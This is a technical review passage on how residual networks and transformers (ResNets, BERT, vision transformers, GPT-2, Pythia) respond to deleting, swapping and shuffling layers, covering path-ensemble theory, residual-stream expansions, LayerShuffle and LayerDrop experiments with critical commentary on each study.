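| 2 | f₂f₁, f₃f₁, f₃f₂ | 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.11 |
| 3 | f₃f₂f₁ | 0.006 |

The total is 1.716, the same as 1.1 · 1.2 · 1.3. Deleting the second block removes the four paths that contain f₂ and leaves 1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.03 = 1.43. Swapping the second and third blocks turns f₃f₂ into f₂f₃ and f₃f₂f₁ into f₂f₃f₁, two sequences that never occurred in training, but leaves the other six paths unchanged.

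Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2ⁿ. A plain network has only the path through all its layers, and any deletion breaks it. In the residual network a deletion leaves half of the paths intact. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the original 2⁵⁴, or one in 1,024. (Veit and colleagues give the factor as roughly 10⁻⁶, which appears to be a slip.)

An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are combined, usually by averaging. Its accuracy changes gradually with the number of members, and losing one seldom matters much. Veit and colleagues saw the same gradual change as they removed or corrupted paths, and concluded that the paths behave like an ensemble and do not depend strongly on one another.

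The multiplication is exact only for linear blocks, as one reviewer objected in the reports published by NeurIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. When a nonlinear block receives a sum, its response differs from the total of its responses to each part. In the earlier two-layer example, with updates 0.1x and 0.05x² and an input of 1, the second block receives 1.1 and adds 0.0605. If it processed the two parts of its input separately, it would add 0.05 for the 1 and 0.0005 for the 0.1, a total of 0.0505. The remaining 0.01 comes from the two parts together, so it can't be assigned to either path. Another reviewer counted only four models in the three-block formula, one for each term before further expansion.

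Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived an expansion that holds for smooth nonlinear blocks. For updates of moderate size, the output of a stack of blocks is approximately

x + Σ fᵢ(x) + Σ Jⱼ·fᵢ(x),

where the second sum runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j, and Jⱼ is the sensitivity of block j at x. The paths through two blocks therefore do not consist of one block applied to the other's output. They consist of a linear approximation of the later block applied to the earlier block's update. In the example this term is 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01, the amount that was missing.

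The expansion also extends the two-layer swap formula to a whole network. Reordering the blocks leaves the first sum unchanged and affects only the second sum and the smaller terms after it, since swapping blocks i and j replaces Jⱼ·fᵢ(x) with Jᵢ·fⱼ(x). Deleting a block removes a term from the first sum. The expansion is consistent with the mild effect of a few swaps, but the pair terms can add up when many blocks move, because their number grows with the square of the depth.

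### Testing whether the paths add up

If the partial networks were members of an ordinary ensemble, averaging their outputs should roughly reproduce the full network's output. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do ResNets Route?* on two networks trained on ImageNet. They ran ResNet-18 with all 256 on/off combinations of its eight blocks, and ResNet-34 with all 65,536 combinations of its sixteen. The average over all combinations matched the full network's top prediction on 0.6% of images for ResNet-18 and 2.5% for ResNet-34.

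They then calculated what each group of blocks contributes jointly. For two blocks, this interaction is the output with both on, minus each output with only one on, plus the output with both off. For the two blocks in the example above, it is 1.1605 − 1.1 − 1.05 + 1 = 0.0105. Larger groups follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting, and the contributions of all groups sum exactly to the full output.

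The squared contributions peaked at groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. In ResNet-18, groups of up to three blocks made up only about 14% of the total. Shrinking every update moved the peak towards smaller groups, as expected from theory, but it also changed the networks' predictions. With updates at 80% of their normal size, ResNet-18 kept its original top prediction on 73% of images. At half size, it did so on 5%.

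These results are strong evidence against treating the partial networks as a set of models with a meaningful average. They are weaker evidence about how many blocks must act together on a given image, because large positive and negative contributions can cancel. Yan and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a distribution of coefficients, not as shares of the output explained. Their networks also have far fewer blocks than the 54-block network, so a typical block probably does a larger share of the computation.

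### Short paths and the gradient

The path picture is more accurate for gradients, which training computes by working backwards through the network. The derivative of a block x + f(x) is I + J, where I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of f. By the chain rule, the derivative of a network of n blocks is a product of n such factors, which expands exactly into 2ⁿ terms.

Most of those paths go through about half of the blocks, because the number of paths through exactly k of n blocks is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), which is largest when k is near n/2. In the 54-block network, more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks.

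To measure how much gradient paths of each length carry, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of images forward through the whole trained network. In the backward pass, they chose k blocks at random, sent the gradient through the updates of those blocks and the skip connections of all the others, and measured what reached the input. They made 1,000 measurements for each length. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. They then multiplied the average gradient size at each length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. This calculation adds the sizes of the gradients and ignores their directions, so it does not measure how much the gradients from different paths cancel.

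They checked the finding by training a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which centres the path lengths on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% with ordinary training, so training does not need the long paths. On this account, very deep residual networks can be trained because they contain short paths for the gradient, which still fades along the long ones.

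The balance between short and long paths may shift during training. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, modelled residual networks using mathematics from the physics of disordered magnets. In their model, short paths dominate at the start, and longer ones gain influence as the network learns to scale up its updates. The model relies on strong simplifications that the researchers acknowledge do not hold, such as treating the inputs on different paths as independent.

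Veit and colleagues used path lengths to explain the deletion results too. After d deletions from n blocks, the share of paths of length x that survive is C(n − d, x)/C(n, x). For 54 blocks the formula gives:

| Blocks deleted | Paths of 5 blocks | Paths of 10 blocks | Paths of 17 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 81% | 69% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.005% |

Deletion mainly destroys long paths. After ten deletions, only 0.04% of the paths that pass through 27 blocks remain, compared with a third of the paths that pass through five. The match with the error curve is suggestive, but the argument holds only if the paths that carry the gradient in training are also the ones that matter for the finished network's predictions, and the retraining experiment does not test this.

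### Why shared weights matter

Averaging the separately trained models in a conventional ensemble cancels some of their errors, because the models make partly different mistakes. The paths of a residual network lack this independence. Each block lies on half of the paths, so changing its weights alters half of the supposed ensemble members. Two random paths through the 54-block network share 13.5 blocks on average. Training also adjusts all the blocks together to reduce the error of their joint output, and no path is trained to classify images by itself.

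Several researchers raised this point early. Littwin and Wolf wrote that the paths are "not a real ensemble due to obvious dependencies". In *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Girshick and colleagues (2016) presented a design that sums many parallel branches within a block. They declined to call it an ensemble because its members are "trained jointly, not independently". Veit and colleagues also say that residual networks are not strict ensembles. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Residual Networks are Exponential Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested weakening "are" to "behave like", and the published title uses that wording.

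Another reviewer proposed a simpler explanation for the deletion results, which is that each block's update may be small compared with the sum of all the updates. The paths might then agree almost completely, like an "echo chamber" in which adding paths brings no new information. Small updates and an ensemble would both produce a gradual decline after deletions, so the smooth curves don't show which explanation is right.

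In *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View*, Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017) measured the updates in a 110-layer network of the same design. The updates were tiny compared with the blocks' inputs, except in the first block of each stage. Those larger updates account for the greater importance of the blocks at stage boundaries. The researchers treat a residual network as an approximation of a continuous process, with each block as one step. If the process covers a fixed distance, doubling the number of blocks halves the length of each step. When they compared networks of different depths, the average update did fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of blocks. Smaller updates would make any one deletion or swap less harmful in a deeper network.

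Veit and colleagues also repeated the single deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth, which skips random blocks in each training batch and so encourages short paths to work independently. This network was only slightly more resilient than the ordinary one, mainly at the downsampling blocks. They took this as a sign that ordinary training already produces paths that depend little on one another. The result is equally consistent with each block changing its input only slightly, since deleting such a block would do little damage even without special training.

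### Refining one estimate within a stage

Small updates alone do not explain how a block can work on an input it never received in training. The reviewer who proposed this explanation noted that a block could add the same vector to the stream for every image. Later blocks would learn to work with the shifted values, so deleting that block would disrupt them all. Since most deletions did little harm, the updates apparently contain no large constant shift.

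As a rival explanation, Greff and colleagues propose that in residual and highway networks a new level of representation begins only at a new stage. The first block of the stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the remaining blocks improve it while each feature keeps its meaning. In the usual picture of deep learning, by contrast, every layer computes a new and more abstract representation from the one before, so removing a layer should leave the next one with unusable input.

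They put this as a statement about averages. Let aᵢᵏ be the value of feature i after block k, and Aᵢ the value that the stage is converging on for the same image. The estimate should be correct on average over all images:

E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ] = 0.

Subtracting the condition for block k − 1 from the condition for block k cancels Aᵢ and leaves E[aᵢᵏ − aᵢᵏ⁻¹] = 0. Since aᵢᵏ − aᵢᵏ⁻¹ is the update of block k, each update must average zero over the data.

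Greff and colleagues tested the condition on a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, using 5,000 validation images and all blocks in its four stages. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero, and the error varied less across images with each successive block. In the fourth stage, which has three blocks, the earlier estimates were too low on average. The researchers think this is probably a weakness in the architecture, but it could equally mean that their description fails there.

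The test is weak. A block that raised a feature by 5 for every cat and lowered it by 5 for every dog would have an average update of zero on equal numbers of each, even though it would be adding new information rather than refining an estimate. The shrinking spread is also hard to interpret. If the target is the stage's own final output, the distance to it must reach zero at the last block, even if the steps are random.

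Visualisations give more direct support. Greff and colleagues reproduce an example in which other researchers followed one filter through the three blocks of a network's first stage and collected the nine image patches that activated it most. After the first block, three patches showed light sources and six showed bright reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections. The filter became more specific but still responded to recognisably the same thing.

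On this reading, deleting a block gives the next block the right features, slightly less refined, and swapping blocks within a stage gives it the same features at a different point in their refinement. Greff and colleagues expect limits to this, because a network could come to depend on a particular order of refinements. They would also expect swaps across stages to do much more harm, but Veit and colleagues' experiment could not include any.

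### Blocks as steps that reduce the loss

Jastrzębski and colleagues gave refinement a direction. Let h be the stream before a block and L the loss. If the update f(h) is small, then

L(h + f(h)) ≈ L(h) + f(h)·∂L/∂h.

The last term is negative when the update points against the gradient, so training favours blocks that move the stream in the direction that lowers the loss. Such a block acts somewhat like a step of gradient descent on the representation of one image instead of on the weights. The average cosine between update and gradient was negative at every block in four kinds of residual network, and more negative in the later blocks. In the last block of the 110-layer network it was only about −0.1, so most of the update was at right angles to the gradient. A negative cosine also fits the ensemble reading, since any small update that improves the prediction will have one.

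The late blocks mostly affected close decisions. Jastrzębski and colleagues picked out images for which a change of less than 10% in probability would switch the answer between right and wrong, and found that the next block corrected a good share of them. They then ran the last block of the 110-layer network 20 more times. The residual stream grew out of control until they scaled the block's output down. With this scaling, the extra runs raised accuracy on about 51 borderline test images from 43% to 53%, but the loss on the whole test set got worse.

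If late blocks all perform similar refinements, one set of weights might serve for many of them. The researchers trained a 110-layer network in which, within each stage, all blocks from the fifth onwards shared their weights. The simplest version did badly, but giving each repetition its own normalisation settings brought the CIFAR-10 error to 6.62%. A 38-layer network with about as many parameters had an error of 6.99%, and the 110-layer network with separate weights had an error of 6.13%. Repeating one block thus gave a little under half of the improvement over the 38-layer network that separate blocks gave.

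## BERT, small image networks and vision transformers: which conditions make order matter less

In the 2016 reordering test, blocks could move only within their own stage. A transformer has no such stages, so any two layers can be swapped, even the first and the last. In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) swapped layers in BERT-base, a language encoder with 12 layers and 110 million parameters. An encoder turns each token of a text into a vector that reflects the words on both sides of it, and a small final step uses these vectors to classify the text.

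The researchers fine-tuned the released model (trained it further) to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing among these three options gets a third of the answers right. After training on 39,271 sentence pairs, the intact model scored 80.14% on 983 test pairs.

BERT normalises the residual stream after each addition, unlike a transformer with pre-normalisation. Its skip path therefore isn't a plain sum, so the swap-error formula describes it only loosely.

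### Swapping and shuffling BERT's layers

Swapping two neighbouring layers without further training lowered accuracy by 2% on average, or about 16 to 20 of the 983 test pairs. A single score on a test this small has a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between swaps mean little.

Zhao and colleagues then tried all 66 possible swaps of two layers. Accuracy generally fell as the distance between the swapped layers grew, which they took as a sign that neighbouring layers are more alike than distant ones. But longer swaps could do more harm even if all the layers were equally alike, because they disturb the order more. Swapping two layers that are d positions apart moves both past every layer in between and reverses the order of 2d − 1 pairs, so swapping layers 3 and 8 reverses nine.

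The trend reversed when the swapped layers were more than nine positions apart, which is true of only three swaps (1 with 11, 2 with 12, and 1 with 12). Accuracy was 62% after swapping layers 1 and 11, and 70% after swapping layers 1 and 12, although the second swap reverses the order of 21 of the 66 pairs of layers. The researchers concluded that the first and last layers are remarkably similar, perhaps because each is close to the input or the output.

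They supported this with a measure of how nearly linear each part of BERT is. They trained a linear map to imitate a part and took the average cosine, γ, between the imitation and the real output. Output vectors in BERT tend to point in similar directions anyway, which flatters any imitation, so they corrected for the average cosine c between random pairs of outputs:

(γ − c)/(1 − c).

For example, the score is 0.8 when γ = 0.9 and c = 0.5. The feed-forward steps were more linear near both ends of the network than in the middle. The attention steps also became more linear towards the end, but the first layer's attention step did not fit the pattern.

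This is weak evidence that the first and last layers are alike. Two linear layers can do different things, and they need not commute. For example, one might double the first number in the stream while the other exchanges the first two. The upturn also comes from only three swaps in one model, so it may reflect something particular to those layers.

To test larger disturbances, Zhao and colleagues kept k randomly chosen layers in place and randomly permuted the rest, making 100 such models for each value of k. Accuracy fell steadily as fewer layers stayed fixed, but the median reached chance only when k was 3 or less. A random permutation leaves one layer in its old position on average, so at k = 3 about eight of the twelve layers have moved. Results varied widely within each group, and at every k many models scored well above chance. Sun and colleagues later also ran reordering tests on BERT-Large,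 a larger model.

### Fine-tuning after a shuffle, and twelve copies of one layer

Fine-tuning for three more epochs (passes through the training pairs) recovered most of the performance lost by swapping two layers. After shuffling, the same fine-tuning brought some models with five or more fixed layers back to the original 80.14% or higher. With fewer than five fixed layers, much of the lost performance could still be recovered.

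The few models that beat the original are only weak evidence that a new order can be better. They were the best of many on a small test, and they had extra fine-tuning that the original did not have when it scored 80.14%.

The speed of the recovery is more informative. Three epochs took fewer than 2,000 weight updates, compared with over a million in BERT's original training. Zhao and colleagues inferred that the layers must be very similar, since they adapted to new positions so quickly. But quick recovery can have other causes. Further training also repaired part of the damage after Xu and colleagues scrambled the numbering of GPT-2's stream, which had thoroughly mismatched the layers and their inputs. Fine-tuning can produce a new solution that reuses old parts, so how much of the old computation survived can't be judged from the accuracy afterwards.

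BERT's layers can change places with moderate harm, but no single layer can replace all twelve, which suggests that the layers are not very similar. Zhao and colleagues built twelve models, each of which ran a different BERT layer twelve times in place of the full stack, and all of them performed at chance. Three epochs of fine-tuning improved them considerably, with the best results for layers 2 to 5 and poor results for the higher layers.

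Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment to explain why ALBERT, a version of BERT in which all layers share one set of weights, performs about as well as BERT. They describe BERT as having an inherent tendency towards such sharing. Their results with copied layers do not settle whether it does, because ALBERT's shared layer is trained from the start to run twelve times in a row, whereas each of BERT's layers was trained to run once, at one depth.

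Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, came closer to testing whether a few shared layers can reproduce an ordinary model. They studied the 12-layer version of DINOv2, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They divided its depth into phases, or runs of neighbouring layers whose output vectors point in similar directions. For each phase, they trained one new layer to run repeatedly and match the output of each original layer in turn. The imitation classified 81.2% of ImageNet images correctly with two new layers and 83.0% with three, compared with 84.5% for DINOv2 itself.

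A few reusable layers can thus perform nearly all of the network's computation, but they have to be trained for it. The new layers also received a signal indicating which depth they were imitating. At an intermediate stage of the project, adding that signal raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2%, so running exactly the same function at every depth was somewhat worse. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) uses one block at every depth with no step-specific weights, so any difference between steps must come from the changing stream.

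Jacobs and colleagues also replaced one, two or three of DINOv2's original layers with other layers from the same model. They call this swapping, although the layers don't trade places. Accuracy held up when the substitute came from the same phase and collapsed when it came from a different one. This fits the failure of the twelve copies, each of which forced one layer to work in every phase.

### Three small networks that differ in one feature

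Zhao and colleagues wanted to find out why BERT's layers tolerate swaps by removing its components one at a time, but BERT could not be trained without skip connections. They instead trained three versions of a small convolutional network to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST: a plain one, one with layer normalisation, and one with a skip connection around every convolutional layer.

Swapping neighbouring layers immediately reduced the plain network to chance accuracy, and adding layer normalisation made no difference. The network with skip connections lost almost none of its baseline accuracy of about 99%, and it also lost far less than the other two under larger shuffles.

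Because the three networks differ so little, comparing them gives better evidence for the role of skip connections than Veit and colleagues' comparison of two networks of very different depths. Zhao and colleagues suggest that attention may make BERT more flexible because the way it mixes tokens depends on its input, but these convolutional networks tolerated swaps without attention.

The plain network's failure is weak evidence of what its layers had learned, because swapping layers in such a network also mismatches their channel numbering. Layer normalisation rescales the activations but does not correct this mismatch.

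It is unclear how far the result extends to BERT. The three networks are much smaller, and digit recognition is so easy that a few layers might do nearly all the computation needed. In a network with skip connections, the other layers could then add almost nothing, and moving them would be harmless for the same reason that deleting a block usually was in the 2016 experiments. Deleting each layer in turn would have tested this. BERT also combines skip connections with normalisation, which none of the three networks does.

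Zhao and colleagues also propose that low-level features are extracted first whatever the order of the layers, so a layer moved to the front would extract them. Their experiments measured accuracy, not features, so they do not test this directly. If they are right, a layer's output should change in an orderly way with its position.

### Vision transformers in random order

Skip connections alone do not make a network independent of layer order, as the shuffled vision transformers in *LayerShuffle* showed. The researchers started from two pre-trained models with 12 layers, ViT-B/16 and a version of DeiT-B, and trained them further on ImageNet or on CIFAR-100. In one group the layers kept their order. In the other, each batch of images passed through the layers in a new random order, and the gradient travelled back through that same order in reverse. The researchers trained five networks for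 each setting and averaged their accuracy:

| Model and images | Ordinary training, original order | Ordinary training, random order | Random-order training, original order | Random-order training, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82.6% | 0.1% | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.1% | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 89.6% | 0.6% | 64.4% | 54.3% |
| DeiT-B, CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 0.5% | 75.0% | 65.0% |

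Guessing would score 0.1% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 1% on CIFAR-100.

The results are consistent with those from BERT, whose median accuracy was also at chance when nine or more layers could be shuffled. The ordinary vision transformers were tested only with all their layers shuffled, so the results don't show how they would perform with just two neighbouring layers swapped. Accuracies on the two tasks are also hard to compare, because a guess is far more likely to be right among three answers than among 1,000.

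Models retrained with their layers in random order kept most of their accuracy when the layers were shuffled. On ImageNet, the retrained ViT-B/16 models scored 20 percentage points lower in random order than the ordinary model did in its original order, and the DeiT-B models scored 15 points lower. On CIFAR-100 the losses were 35 and 22 points. Even in the original order, the retrained models scored 5 to 25 points below the ordinary ones. They still scored 10 to 12 points higher in the original order than in a random one, which the researchers attributed to starting from models that had learned that order.

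A complete shuffle does more damage in some transformers than in others. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reordered the layers of tabular foundation models, which are trained to make predictions from new tables of data. Across 60 datasets, average accuracy was 0.806 in the learned order, 0.650 after shuffling and 0.682 after a complete reversal. The learned order beat the shuffled one on 58 datasets and the reversed one on 56. The averages don't show how much useful prediction remained, because the score from guessing varies between datasets. Reversal did slightly less harm than shuffling, although it is the larger change by Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of layers are in the wrong order. Reversal puts every pair in the wrong order, and a random shuffle only about half.

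### How layers respond to a new position

A layer could become robust to reordering in at least two ways. It might do one thing that works in any position, or it might do different things in different positions. *LayerShuffle* contains several pieces of evidence for the second.

One variant of the method gave each layer its current position by adding a learned list of 32 numbers to its input. This raised the random-order accuracy of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet from 62.8% to 63.6%, but lowered that of DeiT-B from 66.6% to 65.9%. On CIFAR-100 the changes were about as small and again included both gains and losses. If the layers need information about their position, they can apparently get it from the stream.

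In another variant, a small linear classifier attached to each layer predicted the layer's position from the layer's output with 99.99% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the researchers trained the classifiers and the network together, which rewarded the network for making positions easy to read. A layer's output also contains the incoming stream, so the classifier could detect the position there even if the layer didn't use it.

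To see how a layer's output depends on its position, the researchers then ran 1,000 images through a network, changing the layer order each time, and recorded all the outputs of one layer. They plotted these outputs in two dimensions with a method that keeps similar vectors close together. In the model trained with random orders, outputs from different positions fell in different regions without sharp boundaries, and those from positions near the input formed a separate group. The ordinary model showed only rough trends.

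That last result is evidence against the proposal by Zhao and colleagues that ordinary layers take on early or late work according to where they run. If they did, the ordinary vision transformer should also have shown a clear ordering. In this model the adaptation came from the training, but that may not hold in BERT or after a mild swap that leaves the network working.

A vision transformer predicts an image's class from one special token, so the researchers measured how much each layer added to that token. In the ordinary model, the amount varied widely but did not depend on the layer's position. In the retrained model, layers often added more near their original position than far from it. The researchers conclude that a retrained layer contributes when its input resembles what it has learned to handle and otherwise leaves the stream nearly unchanged.

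On this account, much of the robustness comes from layers partly switching off. Running the layers in a random order then acts somewhat like deleting the ones that are most out of place. This would explain why accuracy stays moderate and why the original order is still the best. It also means that a model can work in any order without its layers becoming interchangeable.

The researchers also mixed layers at random from separately retrained networks, and the hybrids performed as well as the networks they came from. These networks all began from the same pre-trained weights, so their streams probably still shared the same numbering. Networks trained from different random starts would not share it.

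### Training with dropped layers

If out-of-place layers mostly switch themselves off, a model that has learned to do without some of its layers might be expected to cope with a random order. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, adapted stochastic depth to transformers for this purpose and called the method LayerDrop. Training skips each layer with a fixed probability p. A model with N layers then runs N(1 − p) of them on average, so the natural setting for a model that will later keep r layers is

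p = 1 − r/N.

The formula gives p = 0.5 for keeping 8 of 16 layers. The researchers used 0.2 in most experiments and found that models tolerated more pruning than the formula suggests.

Removing layers without retraining made ordinary transformers perform poorly. Models trained with LayerDrop still did well, and beat smaller models trained from scratch at the reduced depth. Removing every other layer worked almost as well as searching for the best layers to keep, while removing consecutive layers did more harm, especially if they made up the first or last half of the model. Across many random selections of eight layers from a 16-layer language model, the layers at the two ends mattered most.

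*LayerShuffle* compares the two kinds of training directly on ViT-B/16, using a drop rate of 0.2. The researchers removed layers and ran the rest in their original order:

| Layers kept | Result in the original order |
|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | about 18% after random-order training, close to 0% after LayerDrop |
| 6 of 12 | roughly equal |
| 9 of 12 | both between 70% and 80%, LayerDrop slightly ahead |
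| 12 of 12 | LayerDrop ahead, near the accuracy of the original model |

When the remaining layers ran in random order, the LayerDrop models did badly no matter how many layers they kept. The models trained in random order still worked, and did better the more layers they kept. Training in random order therefore made models somewhat tolerant of missing layers, even though no layers were removed during training, but training with deletions did not make them tolerant of reordering.

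The difference probably comes from the inputs that layers receive during training. LayerDrop keeps the surviving layers in their original order, so layer 8 may receive a stream that lacks the update from layer 6 or layer 7, but never one that already includes the update from layer 11. In random-order training, every layer learns to handle a stream that any combination of the other layers may have changed.

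Jacobs and colleagues trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-100, dropping layers during training at rates from 0 to 0.9. Higher rates made the vectors at different depths more similar and let a few shared layers imitate the network more accurately, though training became erratic at 0.7 and above. Similar vectors don't show that the layers can run in any order. The LayerDrop models collapsed when their layers ran in random order, and Jacobs and colleagues found that shared layers could imitate an untrained transformer even better than a trained one. Some of the similarity between depths therefore comes from the architecture rather than from anything the layers have learned.

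### Gated networks without skip connections

Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022) report in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality* that shuffling layers does not hurt the performance of a type of gated network, including one based on VGG. This seems to show that layer order can be irrelevant even without skip connections, though that depends on what they shuffled and when.

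The design relies on the fact that a ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given image. The researchers split the network into two copies with the same architecture but separate weights. The gating network runs as usual but only supplies a mask for each layer, which lists the neurons that are on. The weight network computes the answer, multiplying each neuron's weighted sum by 1 if the mask lists that neuron as on and by 0 otherwise.

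In the shuffled version, the gating network still runs its layers in the normal order. Only the masks change places on their way to the weight network, so that the mask from layer 1 might control layer 3. For two networks with four hidden layers, the researchers tried all 23 possible reorderings of the masks. For VGG-16 and a 110-layer residual network, whose layers differ in width, they reversed the masks within each group of equal width. In VGG this moves 10 of the 13 masks. The accuracies with a gating network trained in advance were:

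| Network and images | Ordinary network | Gated, masks in order | Gated, masks shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fully connected layers, handwritten digits | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| 110-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.5% |

The scores stayed about the same when the weight network received all ones instead of the image, so the masks alone contained enough information to classify the image. Training both networks together from the start lowered most scores slightly, but shuffling again made almost no difference.

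The researchers shuffled the masks before training the weight network. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2021), an earlier paper on the same experiment, states that each permutation stays fixed during training and testing. When the gating network was trained in advance, the researchers froze it and then trained the weight network on its masks. The 23 reorderings of a four-layer network are therefore 23 different weight networks, each trained separately with its masks already in their new places.

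The researchers' theory explains why this should work. It treats the output as a sum over paths, each passing through one neuron per layer, and a path counts only if all its neurons are on. For a very wide, fully connected network with fixed masks, training depends on how similar any two images x and x′ are by the measure

⟨x, x′⟩ · ⟨G₁(x), G₁(x′)⟩ · ⟨G₂(x), G₂(x′)⟩ · …

Here ⟨x, x′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching input values, and ⟨G₁(x), G₁(x′)⟩ is the number of neurons in layer 1 that are on for both images. If two images share three active neurons in one layer and five in the next, they share 15 active paths, whichever layer comes first. Reordering the masks doesn't change the product, so the weight network can learn equally well from any arrangement.

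A weight network that has already been trained has no such protection. Suppose two layers have two neurons each, the first mask is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). The only active path goes through neuron 1 and then neuron 2. Swapping the masks makes it go through neuron 2 and then neuron 1. There is still one active path, but it uses different weights, which training fitted to other images. The gated VGG can learn with its masks in any order, but its trained weights may depend heavily on the order used during training, so it is not a counterexample to the failure of plain networks under swaps.

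The 2022 paper also extends the theory to networks with skip connections, where the similarity measure becomes a sum over all the smaller networks formed by skipping blocks. The researchers offer this as a theoretical justification for the 2016 deletion results, but it has the same limitation. The formula describes how a very wide network learns when its masks are fixed, but Veit and colleagues removed blocks from trained networks, where a missing block also changes which neurons are on in every later block.

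## Language models: swapping, reversing and parallelising layers

BERT reads a whole text at once, but models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and Llama, predict each token from the ones before it. Experimenters can therefore measure how much a missing or misplaced layer harms these predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports the results of repeating the 2016 deletion test on transformers. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other layer barely raised perplexity.

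Lad and colleagues tested layer swaps as well as deletions in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers and 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each depth, they either swapped a layer with the next one or, in a separate run, deleted the layer, without any further training. They evaluated the models on a million tokens from the Pile, the large text collection used to train Pythia.

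### Swaps do less harm than deletions

The altered models agreed with the original model's top prediction on 72% to 95% of tokens. This range can't include the ends of the network, where some interventions destroyed the predictions. When a model writes text, each changed token becomes part of the input for the next, so a long answer can differ from the original's much more than these single-token figures suggest.

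In all the models, swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of the network changed the output probabilities less than deleting a layer did. A misplaced middle layer therefore still adds something useful. Lad and colleagues take the result as evidence that some of a model's operations commute, but they want further experiments before concluding this. The swap-error formula supports their caution, because the error can be small even if the two layers don't commute exactly.

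The pattern was similar on three benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), ARC-Easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

Models with more layers were more robust, and GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which switches off random activations during training and may encourage redundancy. GPT-2 models also have fewer parameters per layer. GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B are about the same size, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia-1.4B has 24, so deleting a layer removes roughly half as many parameters from GPT-2 XL. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

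Garcia tested true swaps on a newer model, Alibaba's 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Of 102 pairs of layers, the least disruptive to swap was 25 and 26, with a KL divergence of 0.056. Eighteen pairs stayed below 0.10, most of them between layers 15 and 30. The middle layers of this model also tolerate swapping, but even the least disruptive swap had about twice the divergence of the earlier example in which a top probability fell from 0.7 to 0.6.

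### What a moved layer writes

Lad and colleagues also looked at what the swapped layers added to the stream in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They measured the cosine similarity of a moved layer's output to its own usual output and to the usual output of the layer it replaced. As a baseline, they compared neighbouring layers in the intact model.

Moved layers mostly produced their usual output. In the first half of the network, however, when a feed-forward step ran one position early, its output resembled that of the step it displaced even more than its own usual output. This is some evidence that early layers adapt to their position, which the ordinary vision transformer in *LayerShuffle* did not show. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the moved layer receives exactly the input that the displaced layer used to receive. If both outputs partly depend on the input, they will be similar even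 when the layers do different work.

In the second half, the feed-forward steps kept their own direction, which was nearly at right angles to the output of their neighbours. Lad and colleagues read this as specialisation. The outputs of neighbouring attention steps became unrelated in Pythia and more alike in GPT-2. A swap in the second half can thus do little harm even though the feed-forward steps there produce quite different outputs.

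### The first and last layers

Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, wrecked the predictions of every model. The altered models spread probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect in Pythia but left most of GPT-2's predictions unchanged. This difference fits Garcia's sensitivity estimates, which were several times higher for the last layer of Pythia-410M than for that of GPT-2-Medium.

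Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, the table that gives each token its initial vector. This is clearest in Pythia, where the attention and feed-forward steps run in parallel. The first feed-forward step therefore receives no information from other tokens, and can only convert the current token's vector into another vector for the same token. Every later layer was trained with this second vector, and without it the rest of the network receives inputs unlike any in its training.

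The number of sensitive layers at the start and end varies by model. Sun and colleagues skipped and switched single layers in Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, and found it fairly robust except at the first and last few layers. The similarity between vectors at different depths suggested that the beginning and ending groups had two layers each. In Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the ending group was always a single layer.

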